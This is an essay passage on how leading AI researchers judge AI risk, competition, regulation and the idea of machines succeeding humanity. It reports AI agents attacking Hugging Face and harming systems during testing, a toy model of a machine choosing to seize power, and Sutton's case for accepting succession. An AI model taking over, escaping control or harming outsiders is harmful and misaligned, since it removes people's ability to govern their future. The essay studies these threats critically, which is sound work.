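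But Hinton makes an exception for Hassabis, a former colleague at Google. In July 2025 he said that Hassabis "really does understand about the risks" and wants to do something about them, according to Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ calls out tech giants for downplaying risks* (2025). Google DeepMind has still kept up with its competitors. Hassabis says the industry is locked in a commercial and geopolitical race that leaves it less time than it needs.

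### What competition does to good intentions

A simple example shows how well-meaning companies can end up racing. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. Each scores 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 2 if it races while the other slows down, and 0 if it slows down while the other races. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its average scores are:

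Slowing down = 3*p*

Racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than one half. So two companies that distrust each other will both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p* and is always better, so trust no longer helps. A government could change that by taking 2 points from any company that races. Racing would then be worth 3*p* − 1, which is always less than the value of slowing down. The companies would no longer have to trust each other, but everyone would have to trust the government to notice who was racing and to punish them equally.

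The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a fuller model of such a race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model considers how far ahead one player is, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and whether the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other catches up. The more each player thinks the winner will gain, the less room they have for an agreement. So when Donald Trump says that whoever wins AI wins everything, he makes a slowdown harder to negotiate, whether or not he is right.

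### Regulatory capture and open models

LeCun and Ng worry more about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own industry to shut out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation. Capture doesn't require corruption. A safety review that costs $10 million is a small expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it would bankrupt many startups.

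In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for AI regulation by spreading fear. He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Ng made a similar accusation that month, saying that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the idea of a big-tech plot. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping companies that wanted to protect their business by getting open research banned.

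LeCun and Ng instead defend letting developers publish their methods and trained models, so that anyone can study, run and change them. LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. He wants many different assistants, just as he wants many newspapers, so that no company can decide what everyone hears.

But a developer can't recall a published model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Hinton has compared publishing the most powerful models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. LeCun's argument works well if the main danger is a few people using obedient machines to dominate everyone else, but if the danger is that nobody can control the machines, publishing them gives more people the chance to create an uncontrollable one.

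Ng would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He has pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that nobody can make a motor that is safe in every machine. Hinton instead points to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Tom's Guide, he told The Guardian that it showed why releasing a product and suing the maker afterwards was the wrong approach. The example supports his case for an agency like the FDA for AI, since the FDA had refused to approve thalidomide in the United States.

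This is slightly unfair to Ng, because a law about uses can also require approval in advance, as it does for medical devices. His approach is less suited to a system that causes harm before it is put to use, as OpenAI's agents did during testing in July 2026.

LeCun suspects the large AI companies want to be regulated, while Hinton thinks they only say so. "If you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it," Hinton said in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. The best-known test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, and LeCun and Ng opposed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. The companies' responses fit Hinton's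 view better than LeCun's.

Regulatory capture remains possible, because a company can oppose strict rules and support milder ones that suit it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue capture. Albergotti, who reported this in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. But a rule can protect a company from competition even if its head supports the rule out of real fear.

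Marcus shares LeCun's worry that large companies will capture regulators, but he still wants regulation. At the 2023 Senate hearing he warned that badly designed rules could keep out small companies and change nothing else. He wanted a new agency, with independent scientists involved in its decisions, and in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) he urged the public to demand that governments stand up to the industry. He distrusts the companies selling AI as much as the technology itself, because he thinks they exaggerate what it can do. This helps explain why he and LeCun disagree about regulation despite their similar technical views. Marcus thinks citizens can keep a regulator honest, while LeCun expects the largest companies to end up writing its rules.

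### The case for building it from inside

Amodei thinks a careful company can make the whole industry safer by competing in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He therefore thinks it matters who the developers are. If his company stayed out, he argued, others would build the technology anyway, possibly under authoritarian governments.

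He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". When a new recruit says a safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic can also publish safety methods for others to copy.

Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field as well as having more influence. He says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, its safety strategy doesn't explain why it has to lead. He argues that leading encourages others both to copy Anthropic's practices and to build superintelligence faster, which is a bad trade if the practices are inadequate.

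Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention, described the company's reasoning less kindly. He wrote that its staff understood the danger but believed "no one else will act responsibly", so they had to get there first, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher there, largely agreed with him about the danger. He said the company had no plan that would solve alignment for superintelligence and was not on track to have one, but he thought it was trying its best, and he stayed.

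Bengio sided with Coxon. In an open letter published on 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He wrote that the companies' heads faced real constraints from shareholders, profit and the race, and that each company claimed to be the only one that would use the technology morally. He rejected that argument because he thought none of them was ready to build AI safely. He thought their safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because safety work can conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model.

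The usual objection to leaving an AI company is that less careful people will then make the decisions. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he could offer them another place to work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work of LawZero, his nonprofit. That is little compared with what the largest companies spend, so leaving makes most sense for people who think an insider can't change much, or that a safer design would need less money to succeed. Bengio doesn't rely on governments alone either. He wrote that he did not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

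### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had already conceded that building AI carefully was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

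He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they can check how models are trained and report incidents. Some bank supervisors work inside banks in a similar way.
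2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In the example of the two companies, evaluators would raise *p* by giving each company better evidence of what the other was doing. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

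Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) judged the first step credible because it is expensive and exposes the company to bad publicity. The other two would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and the newspaper observed that people would call such an agreement a cartel in any other industry. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) dismissed the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If commercial pressure is as dangerous as Amodei says, that is a reason not to let a company under that pressure set the pace.

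Trust in the evaluators is also in question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm earning $200 million a year from a client has a reason not to upset it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine suspected it too, because one of its funders was co-founded by a man who now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. However, METR has publicly complained that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR protects the company.

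An agreement with China would be even harder to check. The New Indian Express compared it to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

In his second essay, Amodei answered some of this by asking for laws. He proposed risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for the pace of AI in general. According to thezvi, he also opposed a broad federal law that would override state laws. One might expect a company mainly interested in regulatory capture to prefer one weak national law to fifty state laws.

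### Hassabis's watchdog

Hassabis published his proposal two months before Amodei's first essay. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, July 2026), he called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. The new body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

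The body would set benchmarks to decide which models counted as the most advanced. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Musk called it a good starting point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis considered it compatible with Amodei's suggestion of an agency like the one that regulates aviation. Such quick approval from the companies concerned, along with the industry funding, will not reassure anyone worried about regulatory capture. But the plan exempts less advanced models, including those of most startups and universities, so it would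 not burden everyone equally.

LeCun would have a stronger objection if an open model became advanced enough to need approval. Testers might reject it because users could remove its safeguards, but approve an equally capable model that stayed on the developer's own computers. Only companies that kept their models closed would then have the most powerful AI.

The plan also leaves a gap for people who worry about loss of control, because tests before release do nothing about a model that escapes or misbehaves earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not released. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be better placed to notice such behaviour. It is also unclear why other countries would accept American judgements. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted that China had just called for a global organisation open to every country.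 Access to the US market would persuade companies that want to sell there, but not a laboratory whose government wants the technology for itself.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quoted signer Max Tegmark as saying that the company warned the public about recursive self-improvement but boasted of it to investors as a competitive advantage.

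The charge about investors has a basis in Anthropic's filing for its share sale. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

The accusation of broken promises concerns a 2023 policy. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explained that Anthropic had committed not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if that meant pausing while competitors continued. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense if competitors were advancing quickly.

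That is the reasoning of the company in the example that thinks *p* is too low. It shows that competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but not that its leaders are insincere, so it is better evidence for Russell's complaint about the race than for the sort of accusation Hinton makes against Altman.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. In September, a spokesperson had answered similar suspicions by saying the company had called for regulation for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Amodei defended the company's record more fully in a November essay. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can check the claims about its record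 by looking at particular decisions. The promise to stop is harder to rely on because the company has already withdrawn a more specific one.

The signers agreed on little else. They included Tegmark, who wants to ban superintelligence for now, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. The text accused Anthropic of amassing power, so people who think the company is reckless and people who want AI to advance faster could both sign it.

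### Sutton's case against central control

Sutton distrusts central control, whoever exercises it. In a talk in Shanghai in July 2025, he compared proposals to pause AI, limit its computing power or fix its goals with attempts to control what people say, where they work and whom they trade with. He thought both depend on fear and on persuading people that others are too dangerous to trust. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people and AI systems with different goals deal with one another because each side gains. They don't have to agree on a common purpose, and a single authority's mistake can't ruin everything.

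Markets and scientific research often work this way. But people mostly cooperate with others who could refuse, leave or fight back. In 1751, David Hume imagined humans living among rational creatures too weak to resist or retaliate. He wrote that kindness might restrain the humans but justice would not, because they would have nothing to gain from being just.

A hypothetical example shows why the balance of power matters. Suppose a machine gains 1 a year by trading with people and plans 20 years ahead, so trade is worth 20 to it. It could instead try to seize everything people own, which is worth 100, but it would lose 10 in the fight whether or not it won. If its probability of winning is *w*, seizure is worth 100*w* − 10, so trade is better as long as *w* is below 30%. As the machine grows stronger, *w* rises, and the value of trade falls as it learns to do people's work itself.

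Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. But this principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, and it doesn't cover cases where the stronger party can take what it wants.

Sutton could also point out that Luxembourg has survived beside much larger countries. It doesn't need an army as strong as Germany's, because other countries would object to an invasion. Similarly, people might be safe among many AI systems if most of those systems punished any that attacked. This would only work if the AI systems included people in their cooperation. The agents in the July incident cooperated very well with one another, but their victims were outsiders.

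Even so, the objection doesn't justify central control. An authority strong enough to decide who may build superintelligence would have great power over everyone else, so they too would face an unequal partner. No human authority could restrain machines that had become much stronger than people. Central control can help only if it works before then, which is why its supporters want it now.

### Does distrust predict the risk or the remedy?

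Many of the entries below are about situations or institutions, because only a few of the twelve have publicly judged particular people.

| Researcher | What they distrust most | What they would rather rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Most company heads, though not Hassabis | An independent regulator |
| Bengio | Companies in a race | Law and nonprofit research |
| Russell | Companies in a race | Proof of safety, required by law |
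| Christiano | Voluntary promises on their own | Binding conditions |
| Amodei | Authoritarian states, unchecked competition | Careful companies, evaluators and law |
| Hassabis | Unchecked competition | A US-led standards body |
| LeCun | Companies that lobby for AI safety laws | Open research |
| Ng | Companies that lobby against open models | Open models and laws about uses |
| Mitchell | Companies' claims about their own systems | Independent testing |
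| Marcus | AI companies and captured regulators | An independent agency |
| Sutton | Central authorities | Decentralised cooperation |
| Schmidhuber | Attempts to restrict research | Open-source competition |

Distrust of large companies is a poor guide to how much risk a researcher reports. LeCun and Hinton both distrust them, but only Hinton is worried about extinction. The earlier example of persons A and B shows how this can happen. B put the chance of alignment failure at only 2%. If B lost all faith in institutions and put their chance of failing at 100% instead of 10%, B's overall risk would rise from 0.18% to 1.8%, a tenth of A's. If A, who put alignment failure at 50%, came to trust institutions enough to put their chance of failing at 5% instead of 40%, A's overall risk would fall from 18% to about 2%.

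Distrust adds a lot to a researcher's fears if they already think alignment is hard, but little if they think it is easy. LeCun expects AI to be controllable, so his worry about the companies is who will control it. He therefore wants to spread the technology, while Hinton wants to restrict it.

Hinton's history also suggests that his alarm didn't begin with distrust. When he left Google in May 2023, he said the company had acted very responsibly, yet he already considered AI an existential threat. That month he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) reported that by September 2026 he had joined the call to slow down. By then he had also become much more hostile to the companies. His timeline had shortened as well, so his lower opinion of the companies may be only part of the reason he joined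 the call.

He distrusts the US government too. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he ridiculed the president's view that the industry could police itself, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets. He still wants a regulator, presumably because he thinks an independent agency can outlast a president he distrusts. He also thinks nobody will get a second chance if AI takes over, so he would accept a flawed regulator rather than none.

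Trust explains more when researchers agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Bengio and Amodei have given similar risk estimates, though for somewhat different outcomes. Both fear loss of control, say competition makes the danger worse, and want binding law. But Amodei thinks careful people should build the technology in the meantime, while Bengio asks them to leave. Coxon and Hubinger disagreed in the same way within one company. Amodei may trust Anthropic because he runs it, but his disagreement with Bengio is hard to explain by a difference in estimated risk.

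## Would it be a loss if machines replaced people?

Bengio and Amodei disagree about who should build powerful AI, but both want people to stay in charge of it. Sutton rejects that aim. In a 2015 talk, he asked his audience to suppose that AI killed everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In July 2023 he said that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

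Discussions of succession often treat three claims as one: that it will happen, that it would be good or at least acceptable, and that nobody should resist it. A person can believe one of these and reject the others. Hinton thinks succession could easily happen and mostly dreads it. Someone else might think succession would be terrible but that fighting much stronger machines would only make it worse.

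The word also covers very different events. In a violent extinction, machines kill people or destroy what people need to live. In gradual displacement, companies, armies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it decides better, until people have no real say. People might also merge with machines by replacing parts of their bodies and brains. The same person could regard extinction as monstrous and merging as a medical advance, so the loss *L* in the earlier formula depends on which event the person has in mind.

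Doubts about the size of the loss are not confined to a few eccentrics, since the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises shared them.

### Sutton's four steps

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued for the inevitability of succession in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
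3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, but each is open to question.

The lack of a world government makes it hard to stop a technology, but countries have sometimes done so. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, though, and superintelligence may not. Sutton has good reason to expect countries to fail to stop superintelligence for now, but his claim that succession is inevitable requires them to keep failing for as long as the technology is possible.

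His second step is plausible, because brains are physical objects that researchers can study. It is also stronger than the argument requires, since companies already build capable AI systems without understanding most of what happens inside them.

The third step is the strongest. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, while a machine can be as large as a data centre. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best human players. People might still choose to stop, but that depends on whether they can agree, which the first step covers.

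The argument depends most on its fourth step. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, but power among humans also depends on numbers, law, property and ambition. LeCun pointed out in 2023 that Einstein was neither rich nor powerful.

A simple example shows what the step leaves out. Suppose machines acting on their own account control 1% of the economy and their part grows by 10% a year, while the part that people control grows by 2%. The ratio of the machines' part to the people's part rises by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.078, each year. It starts at 1 to 99, so:

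Years until machines control half = log 99 ÷ log 1.078 ≈ 61

By then the people's part of the economy would have more than tripled, so machines could take over most of an economy while people grew richer. But if people owned the machines and the machines did what their owners wanted, this growth would make the owners rich and there would be no succession. Sutton's fourth step therefore requires AI systems that have their own goals and that people fail to control.

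That is a claim about alignment, and the most worried researchers make it too. Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI systems would quickly seek more control (Fortune, 2025). Sutton is closer to Hinton than to LeCun on this point.

Gaining power doesn't require killing those who held it before. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Sutton at a 2023 conference in Toronto that history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo and the great auk count against his claim because humans wiped out both, though few of those responsible set out to destroy a species.

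If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of succession would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which would make it likely but far from inevitable.

The four steps show, at most, that succession will happen, which would not make it good. Everyone dies, but that is no reason to stop treating patients. Certainty has more bearing on whether to resist, because it is pointless to fight something that no effort can change. But even an inevitable event can come sooner or later and go well or badly, and Sutton himself told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes. Anyone who can influence the outcome has a reason to try, and slowing down might help.

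### Why Sutton would welcome it

Sutton has a separate argument for welcoming succession, which begins with how new minds are made. He told Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators. Parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Engineers who design an intelligent machine will understand how it works, so they can change it faster and in more ways, and the machines can then design others. He counts this shift from replication to design as one of the four great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life.

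At a conference in Edmonton in 2025, Sutton said that part of humanity's role is to create machines that will themselves design new things, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He added that philosophy was only a hobby for him. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again described AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and urged people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

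A great change isn't necessarily a good one, as the asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs shows. Today's AI is also a poor fit for Sutton's idea of design. Developers choose a network's structure and how to train it, but they mostly can't explain the inner workings that training produces, so they are more like dog breeders than bridge builders. If designed minds are special because their makers understand them, people have a reason to wait until they understand the minds they are making.

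He also thinks people can choose to see AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing (Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). In Toronto he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people might treat some of them more like citizens. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

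Parents can do without the button partly because children start out weak and grow up slowly, and because nearly all children have a capacity for affection and pity that their parents didn't have to design. Christiano made a similar point in his 2018 essay *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the passage in which he accepted that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants. But he thought it just as accurate to compare AI to the corporations people create. He wrote that one could imagine an automated PepsiCo maximising something like profit instead of automated children making strange art across the universe.

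*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* partly defends the offspring view. It suggests that people who expect nothing of value from such systems are often picturing a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, and that real AI need not be so alien. A language model, for instance, absorbs a great deal of human culture from its training text. But Sutton considers language models a dead end and wants to replace them with agents that learn from their own experience. Those agents could inherit less from people than language models do.

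His last reason is humanity's record, which he called far from perfect. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and this makes him more open to change.

Patel objected that descendants can have terrible values. He said that the Nazis were human, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway. Patel then said that someone in Russia who was unhappy with the tsar would want to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

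Patel made the stronger argument in this exchange. If humanity has managed its affairs badly, there is room for improvement, but that doesn't mean any particular change would be an improvement. It also gives us less reason to trust people at a few companies to design good successors in a hurry.

Sutton warned against feeling entitled to control the future just because humans were here first, and advised people to focus on their own goals and families. But wanting one's children to live and have a say in how they are governed is such a goal.

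When Patel suggested giving AI systems "prosocial" values, as parents try to give their children, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton did not dispute this, and added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people.

The condition is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because if people can really refuse, succession may not happen. Sutton could answer that each person will decide separately whether to rely on AI or merge with it, and that enough will say yes. But the people who say no will still have to live in the world that results, just as shoppers who prefer small shops may lose them when enough others choose a new supermarket.

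He hasn't always been clear about which kind of succession he would accept. He told Jacobin that biological extinction was "not the point", because the light of humanity could continue "without meat humans". In the Wall Street Journal interview, he said that if humans really were holding the universe back, their passing would be all right. But in 2026, an interviewer on the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* asked whether the success of his company, Oak Lab, would make humans irrelevant. "I don't think that's true at all," he said, and predicted that the world would become more exciting for them.

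He may have softened his view or been more careful in front of venture capitalists. The statements are also compatible if he thinks that people could lead interesting lives without being the most powerful beings and that humanity's eventual disappearance would be acceptable.

### Moravec, Minsky and Schmidhuber

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar case long before Sutton. In *Mind Children* (1988) he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He also described how a person might join these machines. A robot surgeon would scan a thin layer of the brain, simulate it on a computer, and let the patient compare the two. If the patient noticed no difference, the surgeon would remove the layer and move on to the next, until the skull was empty and the mind was running on the machine.

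In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the development of robots to evolution. He said the best computer-controlled robots of the time were on the level of simple invertebrates, and he expected robots that learn like mammals within half a century. In his book *Robot* (1999), he advised people to give their machine children every advantage and to bow out when they could no longer contribute.

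Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted the phrase "mind-children" from him. Will robots inherit the Earth? "Yes, but they will be our children," wrote Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*

Minsky was mainly concerned with the limits of human bodies and brains. He cited experiments in which people learned and remembered no more than about 2 bits of information a second. At that rate, someone who studied for 12 hours a day for 100 years would retain:

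2 bits × 43,200 seconds × 36,500 days ≈ 3.2 billion bits

Marvin Minsky expected people to replace worn-out organs, then add to their brains, and finally replace their brains altogether. By then they would have turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". His future is much less threatening than Sutton's because people alive when the change began could still be there when it ended.

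He left two difficulties open. If the surgery only produces a copy that remembers being the patient, the patient has died. And Minsky thought mind-children could think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem like a year. A mind that kept a working human part would constantly have to wait for it, and competitors without one would overtake it. A merged mind could therefore end up with a reason to remove its human part.

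Russell is unimpressed by the idea of merging with AI to keep up with it. He wrote in *Human Compatible* that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, perhaps they have made a mistake somewhere.

Minsky also asked what the mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes. He didn't answer, but his questions show that someone who wants machine successors still has an alignment problem.

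Schmidhuber thinks advanced AI systems will mostly leave Earth, because the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and space contains far more raw material. He also thinks that intelligent beings are most interested in others like themselves, so the machines will study people for a while and then lose interest. He told The Guardian in 2017 that they will pay "as much attention to us as we do to ants".

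The comparison is not very comforting, because builders who have nothing against ants still pave over their nests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered such arguments in 2024. He wrote that Earth's share of the Sun's light is the same fraction as $77 out of $170 billion, but a billionaire with that fortune won't give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Earth would be spared only if the machines cared a little about leaving it alone or found its resources not worth the trouble. Their first factories and power stations would be on Earth, so the risk to people would be greatest before the machines leave.

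### What people would lose

More than eight billion people are alive now, and most moral traditions forbid killing them to make room for better beings. By the same principle, a couple may not kill a grandparent to free a bedroom for a baby, however promising the baby is. This principle is a strong objection to accepting a violent extinction.

This reply is weaker against gradual displacement, in which each step could be legal and nobody would have to die early. But people can lose the right to govern themselves while keeping their lives and even their wealth, as the subjects of a rich colony do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI supplied both, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people.

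People can reasonably claim a right not to be killed, robbed or ruled without their consent, but they would struggle to justify a right to remain the most powerful beings forever. Future humans who were cleverer and more capable than us would not wrong anyone simply by existing, and neither would machines like that.

A successor might also have no experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a future with marvellous technology and nobody to enjoy it a "Disneyland without children". Minsky rejected the claim that machines must lack some vital spark, and he accused philosophers who made it of assuming what they set out to prove. But even if machines can be conscious, a particular machine might not be, and researchers have no agreed test for consciousness.

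Knowing whether machines are conscious may not be enough to answer the question either. Qureshi and Wiblin present the views of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who thinks a being with desires might deserve moral consideration even if it felt nothing. He takes seriously some arguments that make human extinction look desirable, but concludes that people should remain committed to humanity's survival.

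Someone who cares only about how much value the future contains still has a reason to wait. Suppose a human future is worth 1, while a future run by machines is worth 10 if their lives are good and 0 if they have no experiences. If each possibility has a 50% chance, the average values are:

Handing over now = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Finding out first = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Finding out first is better unless the delay loses more than 0.5, or about 9% of the value. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delays lose very little on this scale because the universe will last so long. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Sutton asks people to take the point of view of the universe, and from that point of view a century of caution loses very little. But finding out first only helps if people can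 still refuse once they know the answer, so even a person with Sutton's values has a reason to want controllable AI first.

People can also object out of loyalty to humanity, which requires no such calculation. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", meaning that they unfairly favour one species. The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended such favouritism in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better if they took charge of humanity or got rid of it. He thought that being on the human side would be reason enough for a human to resist them, without having to prove that humans matter to the cosmos.

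Racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind, so loyalty needs limits. Parents may rescue their own child from a fire first, but they may not push another child into it. Similarly, people may refuse to be replaced by machines, but they may not mistreat machines that can suffer, so Sutton's objection to enslaving such machines would still stand.

### Would the worried researchers accept a successor?

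Hinton sometimes makes the same forecast as Sutton. In 2023 he said it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", according to MIT Sloan. He meant this as the worst case. In an interview reported in Goodyear's *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*, he said that if AI took over, "it would mean the end of people."

But Hinton doesn't insist on human control, since the maternal machines he proposes would be in charge. In a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, he said developers should design "the kind of beings we would like to have out there" instead of leaving the design to economic competition. He wanted those beings to care more about people than about themselves.

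If succession means that AI replaces humans as the most powerful beings, Hinton's best outcome is a succession. It might also count as an existential catastrophe, since people would permanently lose control of their future. Hinton wants the successors to put people first, while Sutton wants them free to pursue their own goals and hopes that they and people will cooperate.

Christiano has been more open to a successor that doesn't share human goals. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI that deserves to inherit the future, and Christiano tried to work out in a 2018 essay what would make an AI one. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes his thought experiment, in which people would simulate other civilisations to identify those that might be good successors. He concluded that an aligned AI would still be preferable. One good reason is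 that people with an aligned AI could decide to hand over control later, but they might not be able to get it back from an unaligned one.

Eight years later, Christiano is among the most alarmed of the twelve. He is willing to accept a successor in principle, but he has no reason to expect that systems that companies might train to get high scores would be good successors.

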